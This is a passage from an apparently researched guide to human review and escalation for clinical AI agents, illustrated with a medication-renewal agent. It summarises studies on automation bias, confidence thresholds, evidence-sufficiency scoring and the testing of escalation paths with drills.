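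The trial did not directly test whether physicians catch the AI's errors, because nobody made its advice wrong on purpose. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A clinic that wants two separate opinions should keep the physician's decision in a field that the agent cannot read.

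Outside medicine, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found that delaying AI advice could make people less likely to follow wrong advice but also made them more likely to ignore right advice, so overall performance did not change. A physician who decides on a renewal before reading the draft also has to open the record and do most of the work herself. It would take less work to put the friction that Zhai and colleagues propose at the start, so that she enters the latest potassium result before the draft appears.

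### Showing the source beside each claim

Links to the underlying evidence may help reviewers on average. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw answers from an AI system called CORA, with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

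The danger was that physicians would abandon a correct answer when CORA was wrong. When no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so the questions with convincing but misleading sources may have been harder. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues with a compatible result. Biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy in that study, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

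The duplicate record shows how this could happen in a renewal. The physician opens a link beside the words "potassium normal" and finds a genuine laboratory report with a normal value, but the report belongs to the old record. Because she has checked the source, she feels more confident than before. The display would protect her better if it also showed the record number and listed what the agent had searched for and failed to find.

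### Planted errors as a running check

A clinic can routinely test its own reviewers with the experimenters' method by occasionally adding a draft with a known error to the queue. Airport security does the same with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags. Reviewers would also see errors more often, which might keep them alert.

Planted errors should resemble the agent's actual failures, such as a duplicate record, a result from the wrong date or a symptom that the patient mentioned but the draft omits. A tenfold dose is easy to spot, so planting one would overstate how well the physician catches the agent's mistakes. The physician should know that the clinic plants errors, but not when. The software must keep every draft with a planted error from reaching the pharmacy, even if she approves it.

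If one draft in 50 contains a planted error, a physician who reviews 15 drafts a day will take about 67 working days to see 20 planted errors. If she catches 12, her true catch rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. A sample this size is large enough to identify a reviewer who approves everything but too small to rank colleagues, so the clinic would do better to pool results from everyone on the rota and use them to judge the review point.

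None of the trials above tested the routine use of planted errors. The study by Choudhury and colleagues came closest, because participants learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points accordingly. Their trust declined modestly over the 21 cases, and only in one of the two sets. Feedback within a single session did not make them reliable reviewers, though months of it might have more effect.

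### Independent second checks

A second reviewer helps most if she misses different errors from the first. Two physicians who each miss two thirds of the errors would together miss 44% if their misses were independent. But they read the same draft and are likely to overlook the same errors, and each may check less carefully because the other is also checking.

Other AI models can also provide the second check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomized 72 AI-trained physicians who diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score with a red, amber or green light, based on ratings from three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others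 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the most direct evidence that a remedy works against planted errors, although the trial cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. The result may also apply poorly to a renewal, because the three models were judging advice on a complete written case. If they read the same duplicate record as the agent, all three could give a green light to the same mistake. A pharmacist who asks the hospital laboratory for its latest result provides a more independent check than any number of models reading the clinic's copy.

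### Two interfaces built for review

Some designers have tried to build these ideas into the interface. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-page editor for reports to patients with chronic diseases. The AI drafts each section in a fixed order: what happened, why it matters, what to do next. A chart of the patient's readings sits beside the sentences it supports, and missing data are labelled as missing. The software labels each case urgent, needing attention or stable. If the patient has missed an essential task, such as daily blood pressure checks, the case is automatically urgent. The physician edits the text in place and approves it.

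Three physicians tried the editor on 24 cases. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and rated the drafts at 4.86 out of 10, where 5 meant equal to their usual manual reports. They also rated the time saved at roughly zero, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the physicians' duty to verify everything, however accurate the draft. Nobody timed the reviews or planted errors. The few edits could mean that the drafts were good or that the physicians overlooked faults, and the finding of no safety-critical problems depends on the same physicians' judgment.

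*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, an agent that works up emergency patients without writing any reasoning. At each step a model assigns a probability to every option, and a fixed program carries out the most probable action or orders a test whose probability reaches 0.5. The log records every question, the information available at that point, the probabilities and the rule. In one patient the probability of a clot in the lungs was 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. Because a work-up takes about two seconds, a reviewer can remove a result, rerun the work-up and see whether the decision changes. For the lisinopril renewal, this would show the reviewer that the whole decision depends on one potassium value, so she would know to verify it.

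Bao and colleagues tested the agent more thoroughly than its reviewers. The agent diagnosed 86.5% of 546 past admissions correctly, and they traced each of its four confident errors to a single imaging report. To test review, they had three intensive care clinicians predict whether 72 patients would die, then review the agent's predictions. Each review took a median of 1.2 minutes, but the clinicians had already spent a median of 3.4 minutes on the same patient, so a reviewer new to the case would need longer. The clinicians rated the agent's prediction as at least defensible in 84% of reviews, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that 46% of its 90-day predictions were wrong. Many of those patients' outcomes were hard for the clinicians to predict too, but a reviewer who finds a wrong answer defensible is unlikely to stop it. They report no comparison between reviewers with the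 log and reviewers without it.

### When imperfect review still helps

A low catch rate alone does not justify abolishing review, because a physician who stops a third of dangerous renewals still protects those patients. A fair test compares reviewed answers with those of the agent working alone, and includes the correct drafts that a reviewer makes wrong. The dermatology study provides the counts needed for this comparison across 736 answers.

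| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644) | 577 | 67 |
| CORA wrong (92) | 31 | 61 |

The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's 92 mistakes, almost exactly the one-third that Biro and colleagues found. They also ended up wrong in 67 cases where CORA was right, mostly because they stuck to an initial error. With CORA, the physicians scored 82.6%, better than they did alone but worse than CORA's 87.5%. Everett and colleagues found a similar order. Their AI alone scored 87% in the main analysis, higher than both groups of physicians who used it, but the differences were not statistically significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of GPT-4 in which physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

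A clinician and an AI together can also be more accurate than either alone. This happened in the breast screening study that Jia and colleagues cite, even though the AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. In that study, the AI and the radiologists divided up the cases, and nobody approved the AI's drafts. The result suggests that clinicians add most where their strengths differ from the AI's, and less when they check everything it does.

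Counting all errors equally also undervalues review, because wrongly holding a renewal usually does less harm than wrongly approving one. A reviewer who lowers the service's overall accuracy might still prevent more harm than she causes, as long as her mistakes are mostly renewals wrongly held and the patients have enough tablets left.

Most of these trials also gave the physician and the AI the same written case, so the physician could contribute only her medical knowledge, in which current models are hard to beat. Her main advantage in a clinic is that she can gather more information by calling the patient, noticing that the patient in front of her does not match the record, or asking another hospital for its potassium result. She cannot do any of this if her review consists of reading the agent's summary for 45 seconds.

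## How is an escalation condition written and its threshold set?

Escalation conditions determine which cases the agent sends to the duty physician. If it sent her only the cases that need a person, she would have time to phone patients and chase missing results. The conditions have to be clear enough for staff to follow at 11 p.m. without asking what they mean. Some conditions also depend on a score, so somebody has to use statistics to choose the score below which a case goes to a person.

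### Six parts of a condition

A usable condition has six parts. The trigger is the fact that stops the agent, such as a patient's report that she fainted. The receiver is the role on the rota that takes the case, and the deadline is how soon that person must act. The condition also states what information the agent hands over, what it does while it waits, and what happens if nobody responds.

An escalation condition works best with two deadlines, one for accepting the case and one for resolving it. A message may reach the physician's phone within seconds, but the patient is no safer until someone accepts the case. If the condition sets only a deadline for resolving the case, the clinic may not discover that nobody has started until that deadline passes.

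The handover should give the receiver enough information to begin without repeating the agent's search, which a note reading only "needs review" does not do. For a missing potassium result, the receiver needs the date and source of the last result, the laboratories the agent searched, the number of tablets the patient has left and the patient's phone number.

While the agent waits for a reviewer, it must not send the order, but staying silent can also do harm because the patient may assume that her tablets are on the way. A fixed message that gives the role of the person who will call and the latest time they will call prevents most of these misunderstandings. Because the wording is fixed, a nurse can approve it in advance.

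If nobody responds, the case should move to another person, because a second notice to the same inbox changes little. The chain should end with someone who cannot pass the case on. The worst fallback would be to approve the renewal automatically when time runs out, since patients would then get the least review on the busiest days.

### Kinds of trigger

A single danger sign should be enough to escalate a case, because it makes waiting unsafe whatever the rest of the record shows. For lisinopril, danger signs include fainting and swelling of the lips or tongue, which can block the airway. The condition has to describe the event instead of listing keywords, because a patient who fainted may write that she "came over funny and woke up on the kitchen floor".

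A rule that escalates high potassium results does not escalate a case with no result. It is safer to specify what the agent must have before it may continue, for example "renew only with a normal potassium result from the past six months", so that a missing result automatically sends the case to a person. The same approach covers out-of-scope requests. If the agent may only renew lisinopril at an unchanged dose, a request for a stronger tablet or an additional sleeping pill also goes to a person, and the clinic doesn't need a separate rule for each possible request.

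Disagreement between checks is a useful trigger for escalation when the checks use different sources. For example, a photograph of the label may show 10 mg while the pharmacy history shows 20 mg, and either could be out of date. Comparing two runs of the agent on the same record is a weaker check.

A patient who asks for a person should get one without having to give a reason. If the agent first offers to help with the problem, some patients will give up. These requests take staff time, but a sudden rise in them could be an early sign that something is wrong with the agent.

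The remaining condition, low confidence, differs from the others because its number can't be interpreted on its own. Clinical guidance can help a pharmacist decide how old a potassium result may be, but not whether this agent should stop at a confidence of 0.7 or 0.9. For that, she needs data on how often the agent is right at each confidence level.

### Three conditions for the renewal agent

The table gives three conditions in full. The times are examples, and each clinic would set its own.

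| Part | Fainting | No recent potassium result | Newer prescription at another dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The patient reports, in any words, that she has fainted or collapsed since the last renewal | The record has no potassium result from the past six months that the software has matched to this patient | The pharmacy history shows a later lisinopril prescription with a different dose or schedule |
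| Receiver | Duty physician, or the on-call clinician at night | Duty physician | Clinic pharmacist |
| Deadline | Accept within 10 minutes and phone the patient within 30 | Accept within two working hours and decide by the end of the next working day, or the same day if she has fewer than five days' tablets | Accept within two working hours and settle the dose within one working day, or the same day if she has fewer than five days' tablets |
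| Information handed over | Her exact words, all current drugs, the last blood pressure and potassium with dates, and her phone number | Date and source of the last result, laboratories searched, where she says she had her last test, tablets left | Both prescriptions with dates and prescribers, the label photograph, the dose she says she takes, tablets left |
| Agent meanwhile | Stops the renewal, shows the emergency number and tells her who will call | Holds the draft and tells her when to expect an answer | Renews neither dose and tells her that a pharmacist will call |
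| If nobody responds | The software phones a second clinician after 10 minutes and the medical director after 20 | The case goes to the second physician on the rota, then to the medical director | The case goes to the duty physician, then to the medical director |

The condition on newer prescriptions adds a time limit to the Utah rule that had none. It also gives some protection against a duplicate record, because the pharmacy history comes from outside the clinic. The potassium condition gives no such protection if the old record contains a recent normal result.

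Before adopting the deadlines, a clinic should estimate how many cases will meet each escalation condition. If it gets 100 requests a day and a fifth of the patients have no recent potassium result, the duty physician will receive 20 cases from that condition alone, more than the 15 she has time for. Accepting older results would reduce the number but weaken the protection. The clinic could instead remind patients to have the blood test a month before their tablets run out.

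### Escalation through tiers of AI agents

Written conditions cover only the situations their writers foresaw. Another approach is to have several AI agents read each case and decide whether it needs more attention. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built such a system, modeled on a hospital team in which a nurse may consult a physician and the physician a specialist.

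One model chooses the roles that a case needs, such as pharmacist or cardiologist, and another assigns them to three tiers. Tier 1 has at most three agents, tier 2 at most two, and tier 3 at most one. Each agent returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasons, and a yes-or-no flag for escalation. Either a single agent's flag or a joint decision by the tier is enough to propose escalating the case. The tier above then accepts the case or returns it with comments. Tier 2 accepted 85.0% of the cases proposed by tier 1, and tier 3 accepted 70.1% of those proposed by tier 2. A final agent reads all the opinions and writes the assessment. The system can also request human review.

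In one of the paper's examples, a doctor has prescribed the wrong drugs to a dialysis patient and asks for a 50-word apology to text to her. The agent in the pharmacist's role treats the case as high-risk and escalates it, and the system recommends an immediate investigation of the error. The approach has an advantage in cases like this, because few people writing escalation conditions would think to include requests for an apology.

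The system tended to request human review when the last agent was more confident. It had rated most of the cases with confidence above 0.90 as high or critical risk. Kim and colleagues call this counterintuitive and conclude that the system recognizes when the stakes require human judgment. A simpler explanation may be that the confidence score refers to the agent's own risk rating, so an agent that is sure a case is dangerous will report high confidence and request review. Under either explanation, low confidence cannot be the only trigger. For example, if a renewal agent is 99% sure that a patient fainted, it should escalate the case because of the fainting.

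With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the system scored highest on four benchmarks. On a set of difficult medical prompts, 64.6% of its responses were appropriate, against 60.6% for the next-best method, and on medical triage it scored 62.0% against 57.1%. The result on a fifth benchmark, MedSafetyBench, is hard to interpret because the paper describes lower scores as safer but marks the highest as best. The paper's finding that the first tier contributes most to safety is also hard to interpret because it comes from that benchmark.

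Kim and colleagues also tried the system on 20 triage scenarios with six doctors. It got 8 right (40%) alone and 12 (60%) with the doctors' feedback, which never turned a right answer into a wrong one. The doctors alone averaged 51.8%. With only 20 scenarios, the gain of four is encouraging but uncertain. The doctors agreed moderately on whether human oversight had been necessary but hardly at all on how appropriate the system's recommendations were, so even experts may find it hard to judge whether an escalation was right.

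The published procedure has no deadline or fallback. It hardly needs them, because the tiers are software and averaged about 19 seconds per case in the paper's cost tests. A clinic that put a duty physician above tier 3 would have to add both.

### The reliability of the agent and its reviewers together

Whether the trigger is a score from one agent or a flag from several, a clinic still has to decide how many cases should go to people. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to work this out. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, and most of the authors work for Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. Their method judges the agent and its reviewers as one system:

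R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

R is the share of all cases that end up right. The agent finishes a share c of the cases alone and gets a share a of those right. People handle the remaining 1 − c and get a share h of those right. The clinic sets a threshold for the agent's confidence, and a higher threshold sends more cases to people. It chooses the cheapest threshold that reaches a target for R, usually the one with the least human review.

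Chatrath and colleagues tested the method on 750 clinical audits with 16 AI systems. An audit question might be whether a patient in intensive care developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to search the patient's record, apply the clinical definition, answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and give its confidence in that answer. The researchers used half of the audits to choose each system's threshold and the other half to check it. Nobody reviewed the escalated audits, and the researchers instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right.

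The target was 76% reliability, and a system qualified only if a cautious lower estimate of R reached it.

| System | Right without review | Sent to people | Estimated R | Lower estimate | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

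For example, Sonnet 5 finished 70.4% of the audits alone and got about 84% of those right, which contributes 59 percentage points to overall accuracy. The other 29.6% went to reviewers, who are assumed to get 90% right, which adds almost 27 points and brings the total to about 86%.

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without human review, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. Its confidence scores were less reliable for identifying wrong answers, so more cases had to go to reviewers to catch enough errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, which allowed so few thresholds that only reviewing every case met the researchers' requirement.

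GLM-5.2 barely reached the target on the raw estimate and missed it on the lower estimate. Better reviewers would not have made it pass, because reviewers saw only about one case in nine. The paper reports the lowest reviewer success rate at which each qualifying system would still pass, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A clinic can measure its own reviewers' success rate and compare it with these minimums instead of assuming the reviewers are good enough.

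A target of 76% would be far too low for prescriptions but may be tolerable for audits of past care, which do not directly change a patient's treatment. R is an average of a and h, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. In these tests the agents' unreviewed work was always less than 90% correct, so with reviewers at 90% accuracy, no threshold could have brought the system above 90%.

The audits also show that an agent's stated confidence can vary little even when its accuracy varies widely. Across the 16 systems, "yes" answers were right 85.6% of the time, with an average confidence of 89.4%. Answers of "indeterminate: medically ambiguous" were right only 33.6% of the time, with an average confidence of 79.7%. Chatrath and colleagues added a rule that sent every indeterminate answer to a person regardless of confidence. The average share of cases under review fell from 53.0% to 48.9%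 over the range of targets they tried, although they had expected the rule to waste reviewers' time. A plain written trigger can therefore be as efficient as a confidence threshold and is easier for staff to understand.

### A score for the evidence instead of the answer

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, looked for a better signal than stated confidence. They used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that a hospital can run on its own computer so that patient data never leave the building. In their main test, the model interviewed 551 simulated patients, ordered tests and gave diagnoses. The patients' histories came from real hospital records and covered seven common acute conditions. Working alone, the model diagnosed 84.0% of cases correctly.

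The researchers compared four signals for deciding which of these diagnoses to accept without a clinician.

- **Token probability** is the average probability the model gave to each word or word fragment as it wrote the diagnosis.
- **Direct probability** is a number between 0 and 1 that the model writes when asked whether the evidence is sufficient.
- **Five-run consistency** is how closely the diagnoses agree when the model repeats the whole consultation five times.
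- **Evidence sufficiency** also concerns the evidence, but the software calculates it from the model's internal probabilities instead of letting it write a number.

The software calculates the evidence-sufficiency score when the model is ready to submit a diagnosis. It hides the diagnosis and the reasoning behind it, then gives the same model only the history, examination, laboratory results and scans. It asks whether these are enough to support a diagnosis, with five possible answers from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". The software reads the probability the model gives to each answer and corrects for any answer the model would favor even without a case. It then assigns the answers values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and averages them, weighted by the corrected probabilities. If those probabilities were 70% for the top answer and 30% for the next, the score would be 0.7 × 1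 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.925.

The model is not shown its own diagnosis when it rates whether there is enough information, which keeps a persuasive but wrong explanation from raising the score.

When the researchers accepted the half of the cases with the highest scores, 98.91% of the accepted diagnoses were right. Five-run consistency gave the same figure but needed about five times as much computing. Token probability gave 89.82%. With direct probability, the model answered 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases, so a threshold that accepted half of the cases fell in the middle of a large tie. With a target of 98%, the share of cases a hospital could accept ranged from 40% to 60% depending on how it broke the ties. The evidence-sufficiency score was different for each of the 551 cases.

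### Three tiers and a 95% target

A good result in one set of patients may not hold in another, so Qiu and colleagues add a test that each hospital would run before launch. The test uses a calibration set of past cases with known diagnoses and requires at least 95% of the accepted diagnoses to be correct.

1. The agent works through the calibration cases once each. The hospital sets the threshold at the evidence-sufficiency score that half of them reach, and checks whether the accepted half meets the target.
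2. If it does not, the agent runs each case five times. The hospital checks the half with the most consistent answers, using the diagnosis on which the runs agree.
3. If that fails too, the agent accepts nothing and every case goes to a clinician.

Once the hospital sets the threshold, it stays fixed, and the software compares each new patient's score with it. Qiu and colleagues chose the 50% share in advance because, when they searched the calibration set for the threshold that accepted the most cases, the results often fell short on new cases. Chatrath and colleagues had the same problem, so they aimed five points above the target when choosing a threshold. Across their range of targets, 95% of the resulting policies passed the later check, compared with 46% without the margin.

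To meet the target, a raw rate above 95% is not enough. The hospital calculates the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of the true rate that allows for the size of the sample:

L = [p + z²/2m − z√(p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m²)] ÷ (1 + z²/m)

Here m is the number of accepted cases, p is the share of them that are correct, and z is 1.645, the value for one-sided 95% confidence. L should therefore exceed the true rate in only about 5% of samples.

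The paper's results for two whole groups of patients illustrate the rule. The first group covers seven acute conditions. The second is 599 patients with acute abdominal pain, where the agent was right in 96.67% of the accepted half. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Accepted cases | Right | Raw rate | Top of the formula | Bottom | Lower bound | Meets 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
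| Seven acute conditions, 276 | 273 | 98.9% | 0.9827 | 1.0098 | 97.3% | Yes |
| Abdominal pain, 300 | 290 | 96.7% | 0.9535 | 1.0090 | 94.5% | No |

The abdominal group fails even though its raw rate is above the target, because a true rate slightly below 95% could easily produce 290 correct answers out of 300.

In the paper, the hospital certifies the agent on calibration sets rather than whole groups. For both the acute conditions and abdominal pain, the calibration set had 300 cases, of which the agent accepted 150. The formula then allows three errors (a lower bound of 95.1%) but not four (94.2%). At the whole groups' error rates, 150 accepted cases would contain between one and two errors for the acute conditions and five for abdominal pain. Consistent with this, when Qiu and colleagues randomly divided each group into a calibration set and a test set 200 times, a single run passed in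 98% of the divisions for the acute conditions and 17.5% for abdominal pain.

The rule is strict when samples are small. An agent with no errors needs 52 accepted cases to pass at 95%, and an agent with one error in 60 fails. A renewal service with a limit of 1 wrong renewal in 500 would need 1,351 accepted cases in a row without an error.

### Where the method refused automatic acceptance

For abdominal pain, running the agent five times usually solved the problem. In one case, the scan showed gallstones with few other signs of inflammation. The agent wrongly diagnosed biliary colic in its first run and correctly diagnosed an inflamed gallbladder in the other four. The evidence was sufficient, so the evidence score was high (0.853), but the agent had misread it. Repeated runs can catch this kind of mistake, which the score cannot detect. With the five-run tier available, the accepted cases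 in the test set met the target in 96% of the divisions.

In other groups the method mostly or always sent everything to clinicians.

| Group | Right in the accepted half, single run | Divisions in which every case went to clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed specialties, 274 cases | 55.5% | 100%, even with the target lowered to 90% |
| Liver cancer, full records, 181 cases | 98.9% | 72% |
| Liver cancer, radiologists' conclusions removed | 94.5% | 98.5% |
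| Liver cancer, no imaging reports | 84.6% | 100% |

The mixed-specialty cases were too hard for the small model. In a case of tuberculosis affecting the brain, three of the five runs found a positive tuberculosis test, but each gave a different wrong diagnosis. Larger models did better, getting up to 86.1% of the accepted half right, but still failed.

In the liver cases, the agent had to distinguish between two cancers using records made before surgery. With full records, the accepted half contained only one error, but the calibration set had only 60 accepted cases, so the agent failed whenever that error was among them. The refusals may have been justified, because every accepted case was the more common cancer, and over all 181 cases the agent did no better than a simple search for cancer terms in the imaging reports. It may have been repeating the radiologist's conclusion. Its accuracy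 fell when the researchers removed the conclusions, and running it five times reproduced many of the same errors.

This matters for a renewal service, where missing data is the main danger. The evidence score did not stop the agent when the imaging was missing, because the method accepts the better half of any calibration set, however poor the records are. Only the comparison with the known diagnoses revealed the problem. The score would not reveal a duplicate record either, so a clinic would still need written conditions for missing results and doubtful matches.

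The results are also limited because the patients were simulations based on past records and an AI model judged the correctness of most diagnoses, although a second model agreed with it in 99.5% of the main cases. Qiu and colleagues warn that a hospital cannot copy another's threshold. The 95% target was also close to the highest the method could certify. When the researchers raised it to 98%, the method sent every case to clinicians in more than 85% of the divisions, even for the seven acute conditions.

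### Adding the reviewers

The 98.9% figure applies only to the cases that no clinician sees. Qiu and colleagues did not test how well clinicians handled the other half, but READY's formula can estimate the effect of their performance. The reviewer success rates in this table are assumptions.

| Sent cases that reviewers get right (assumed) | All cases right |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 94.5% |
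| 80% | 89.5% |
| 70% | 84.5% |

If reviewers get 90% of the escalated cases right, overall accuracy is 0.5 × 98.9% + 0.5 × 90%, or about 94.5%. If they get 70% right, it is 84.5%, barely above the 84.0% that the agent achieved alone, because the agent was already right in about 69% of those cases. Reviewers would have to get about 91% right to bring overall accuracy to 95%.

That may be difficult, because the sorting sends clinicians the hardest cases. Of the agent's 88 wrong diagnoses, 85 were in the half that went to clinicians, so nearly a third of the diagnoses they received would be wrong. If they corrected only a third of those, as physicians did in the portal-message and dermatology studies, and changed none of the correct ones, overall accuracy would be about 89%.

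Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend that the review screen hide the agent's diagnosis and reasoning by default, and show the evidence with a warning that the case scored low. For a renewal, the physician would see the potassium results, the pharmacy history and the reason for the escalation, but not a draft "renew" decision. She would spend longer on each case than if she only had to approve a draft. A clinic can find that extra time more easily if the agent sends her half of the cases instead of all of them.

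## How are escalation conditions tested?

A clinic tests its escalation conditions by giving the agent cases that the clinic already knows should or should not be escalated, then counting missed and unnecessary escalations. Counting these errors is easy, but it is harder to agree on which cases should be escalated, collect enough of them, and find out whether anyone acted after the agent escalated a case.

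### Labeling the cases

Clinicians first label each test case as "must escalate," "must not escalate," or "either is acceptable." They should work separately, without seeing the agent's answer. The third label keeps the clinic from counting reasonable differences of opinion as errors.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) similarly labeled cases to test a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Three physicians independently placed 60 written cases on a four-level scale from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department". They accepted only one level for half of the cases and two neighboring levels for the other half. Their agreement was almost perfect, with a kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). All three worked from guidelines that one of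 them had compiled, which probably increased their agreement.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found much lower agreement on psychiatric cases. Fifty clinicians rated the cases, and two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. If a single physician labels all of a clinic's test cases, the test partly measures how closely the agent's answers match that physician's opinions.

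Training the labelers may help. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, a protocol for a study at seven centers, requires its experts to have at least five years of triage experience and to practice on shared scenarios before they start judging. A clinic could do this on a small scale by having two pharmacists and a physician label the same 20 renewal requests, discuss their disagreements, then label the rest separately.

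Past requests can supply the ordinary test cases. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* draws its cases from first-contact records of Germany's medical on-call service. But emergencies are rare among renewal requests, so clinicians will have to write most of the emergency cases.

### Cases on either side of a threshold

Next, the clinic adds pairs of cases that differ in one fact. To test the six-month limit on potassium results, it can use a request made on December 5. A result dated June 6 should let the agent continue, and a result dated June 4 should stop it. A three-year-old result would stop almost any agent, so it is a poor test of whether this one applies the six-month limit correctly. The clinic can write similar pairs for the dose and the number of tablets left.

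Escalation conditions that depend on wording also need to be tested with pairs of similar statements. For example, "I fainted on Tuesday" must trigger escalation, but "I nearly fainted when I saw the bill" must not.

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested how well 15 chatbots judged the urgency of psychiatric cases. For each of 28 combinations of a psychiatric problem and a risk, they wrote cases at four levels of urgency. The chatbots recognized 94.4% of the emergencies but correctly classified only 19.6% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. A test with only emergencies and trivial complaints would have missed this weakness.

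Stray remarks also change answers most in borderline cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues added remarks to cases, such as a friend's opinion that the problem was nothing serious. In cases with two acceptable urgency levels, the share of answers that changed level rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. The remarks had no significant effect in cases with one right level. Only about half of the changes were toward less urgent care, and nearly all of the answers stayed within the range that the physicians had accepted. Still, a clinic could easily add "my daughter says I'm just tired" to its borderline cases and check whether the answers change.

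### Danger signs that come late, vaguely or in another language

A written case gives the agent every fact at once, but patients reveal facts gradually. Testers can imitate a gradual conversation with a simulated patient, usually another AI model given a case file and instructions about how to talk. They keep the facts the same and vary the order. In one run the patient reports fainting in her first message, and in another she mentions it in her eighth, after several questions about her tablets.

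Language models may handle the second run badly. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models assign an emergency urgency level at five points in a conversation between a nurse and a patient. They scored the answers on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct level and 0 is chance. With the complete written record, the best model scored 0.70. All six did worse with the conversation, and their scores did not improve significantly as they received more of it. Removing the first four turns, in which the patient explains why she came, changed the scores, but removing later turns had almost no effect.

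The two models asked to list the danger signs in the later turns could do so, but they did not use those signs to correct the urgency level. On 50 conversations where models and clinicians could choose when to decide, three expert clinicians waited longer and scored at least 0.88, while the best model scored 0.30. AI models had written most of the conversations, so the gap might differ with real patients. Still, the result suggests a remedy for the renewal agent, which is to add a separate program that only checks every message for danger signs.

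Simulated patients who give vague answers test whether an agent asks good questions. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) used patients simulated from 4,041 real emergency visits. Each patient's persona determined how much they said and how well they remembered, but did not change the medical facts. After ten questions, 11 models had obtained 58.1% to 68.0% of the facts the patients could have given them. For medical history and drugs, which matter most to a renewal, the range was 43.1% to 56.5%. Triage does not require a complete history, so a missing fact is not necessarily an error, but an agent cannot escalate a case because of a fact it never obtained.

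For tests in another language, a clinician who speaks it should write the patient's lines, because translated lines are tidier than the way patients talk. A Spanish speaker might describe a dizzy spell as "se me fue la cabeza", literally "my head went away". Running the same cases in both languages shows whether the agent misses more cases in one language than in the other.

### Testing the whole path

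So far the test ends when the agent flags a case, but the patient is not safe until the message arrives and a clinician acts on it. If the agent flags 95% of emergencies, 98% of those messages arrive, and a clinician acts in time on 95% of the messages that arrive, only about 88% of emergencies get help in time. Dinc and Ardic therefore want evaluations to cover escalation behavior and the reliability of the whole task.

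The University of York's *Handling change during operation*, a guide to handovers between AI and clinicians, recommends practicing hazard scenarios in simulation and then in dry runs inside the care environment. The aim is to check that the procedure works and that the organization can follow it. For the renewal service, a staff member could pose as a patient, with a test record and a real phone number, and report fainting. The clinic would log when the agent escalated the case, when the message arrived, when someone accepted the case, when that person phoned, and what advice they gave.

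| Drill | Setup | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | The "patient" reports fainting at 11 p.m. | The on-call clinician accepts within 10 minutes and phones within 30 |
| Absent receiver | The on-call clinician ignores the message by arrangement | The software phones a second clinician after 10 minutes, and the medical director after 20 if the second does not answer |
| Failed message | IT staff disconnect the messaging service | The software detects that nothing arrived and uses another route |
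| Swapped shift | Two clinicians trade shifts an hour beforehand | The message reaches the one who is on duty |

A failed message is probably the hardest fault to find without a drill, because the software may record it as sent even though no phone received it. The fallback should use a different service from the one that failed. During every drill, the agent should still show the "patient" the emergency number.

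Hospitals already time exercises of this kind. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* (2026) describes one in which researchers used location trackers to measure how long triage took and how often it was right. Staff assigned 75.4% of the simulated casualties to the expected category, and identified the most urgent ones fastest. A clinic needs only timestamps to measure speed, but it should also record whether the advice was correct, because a drill fails if someone responds quickly with the wrong advice.

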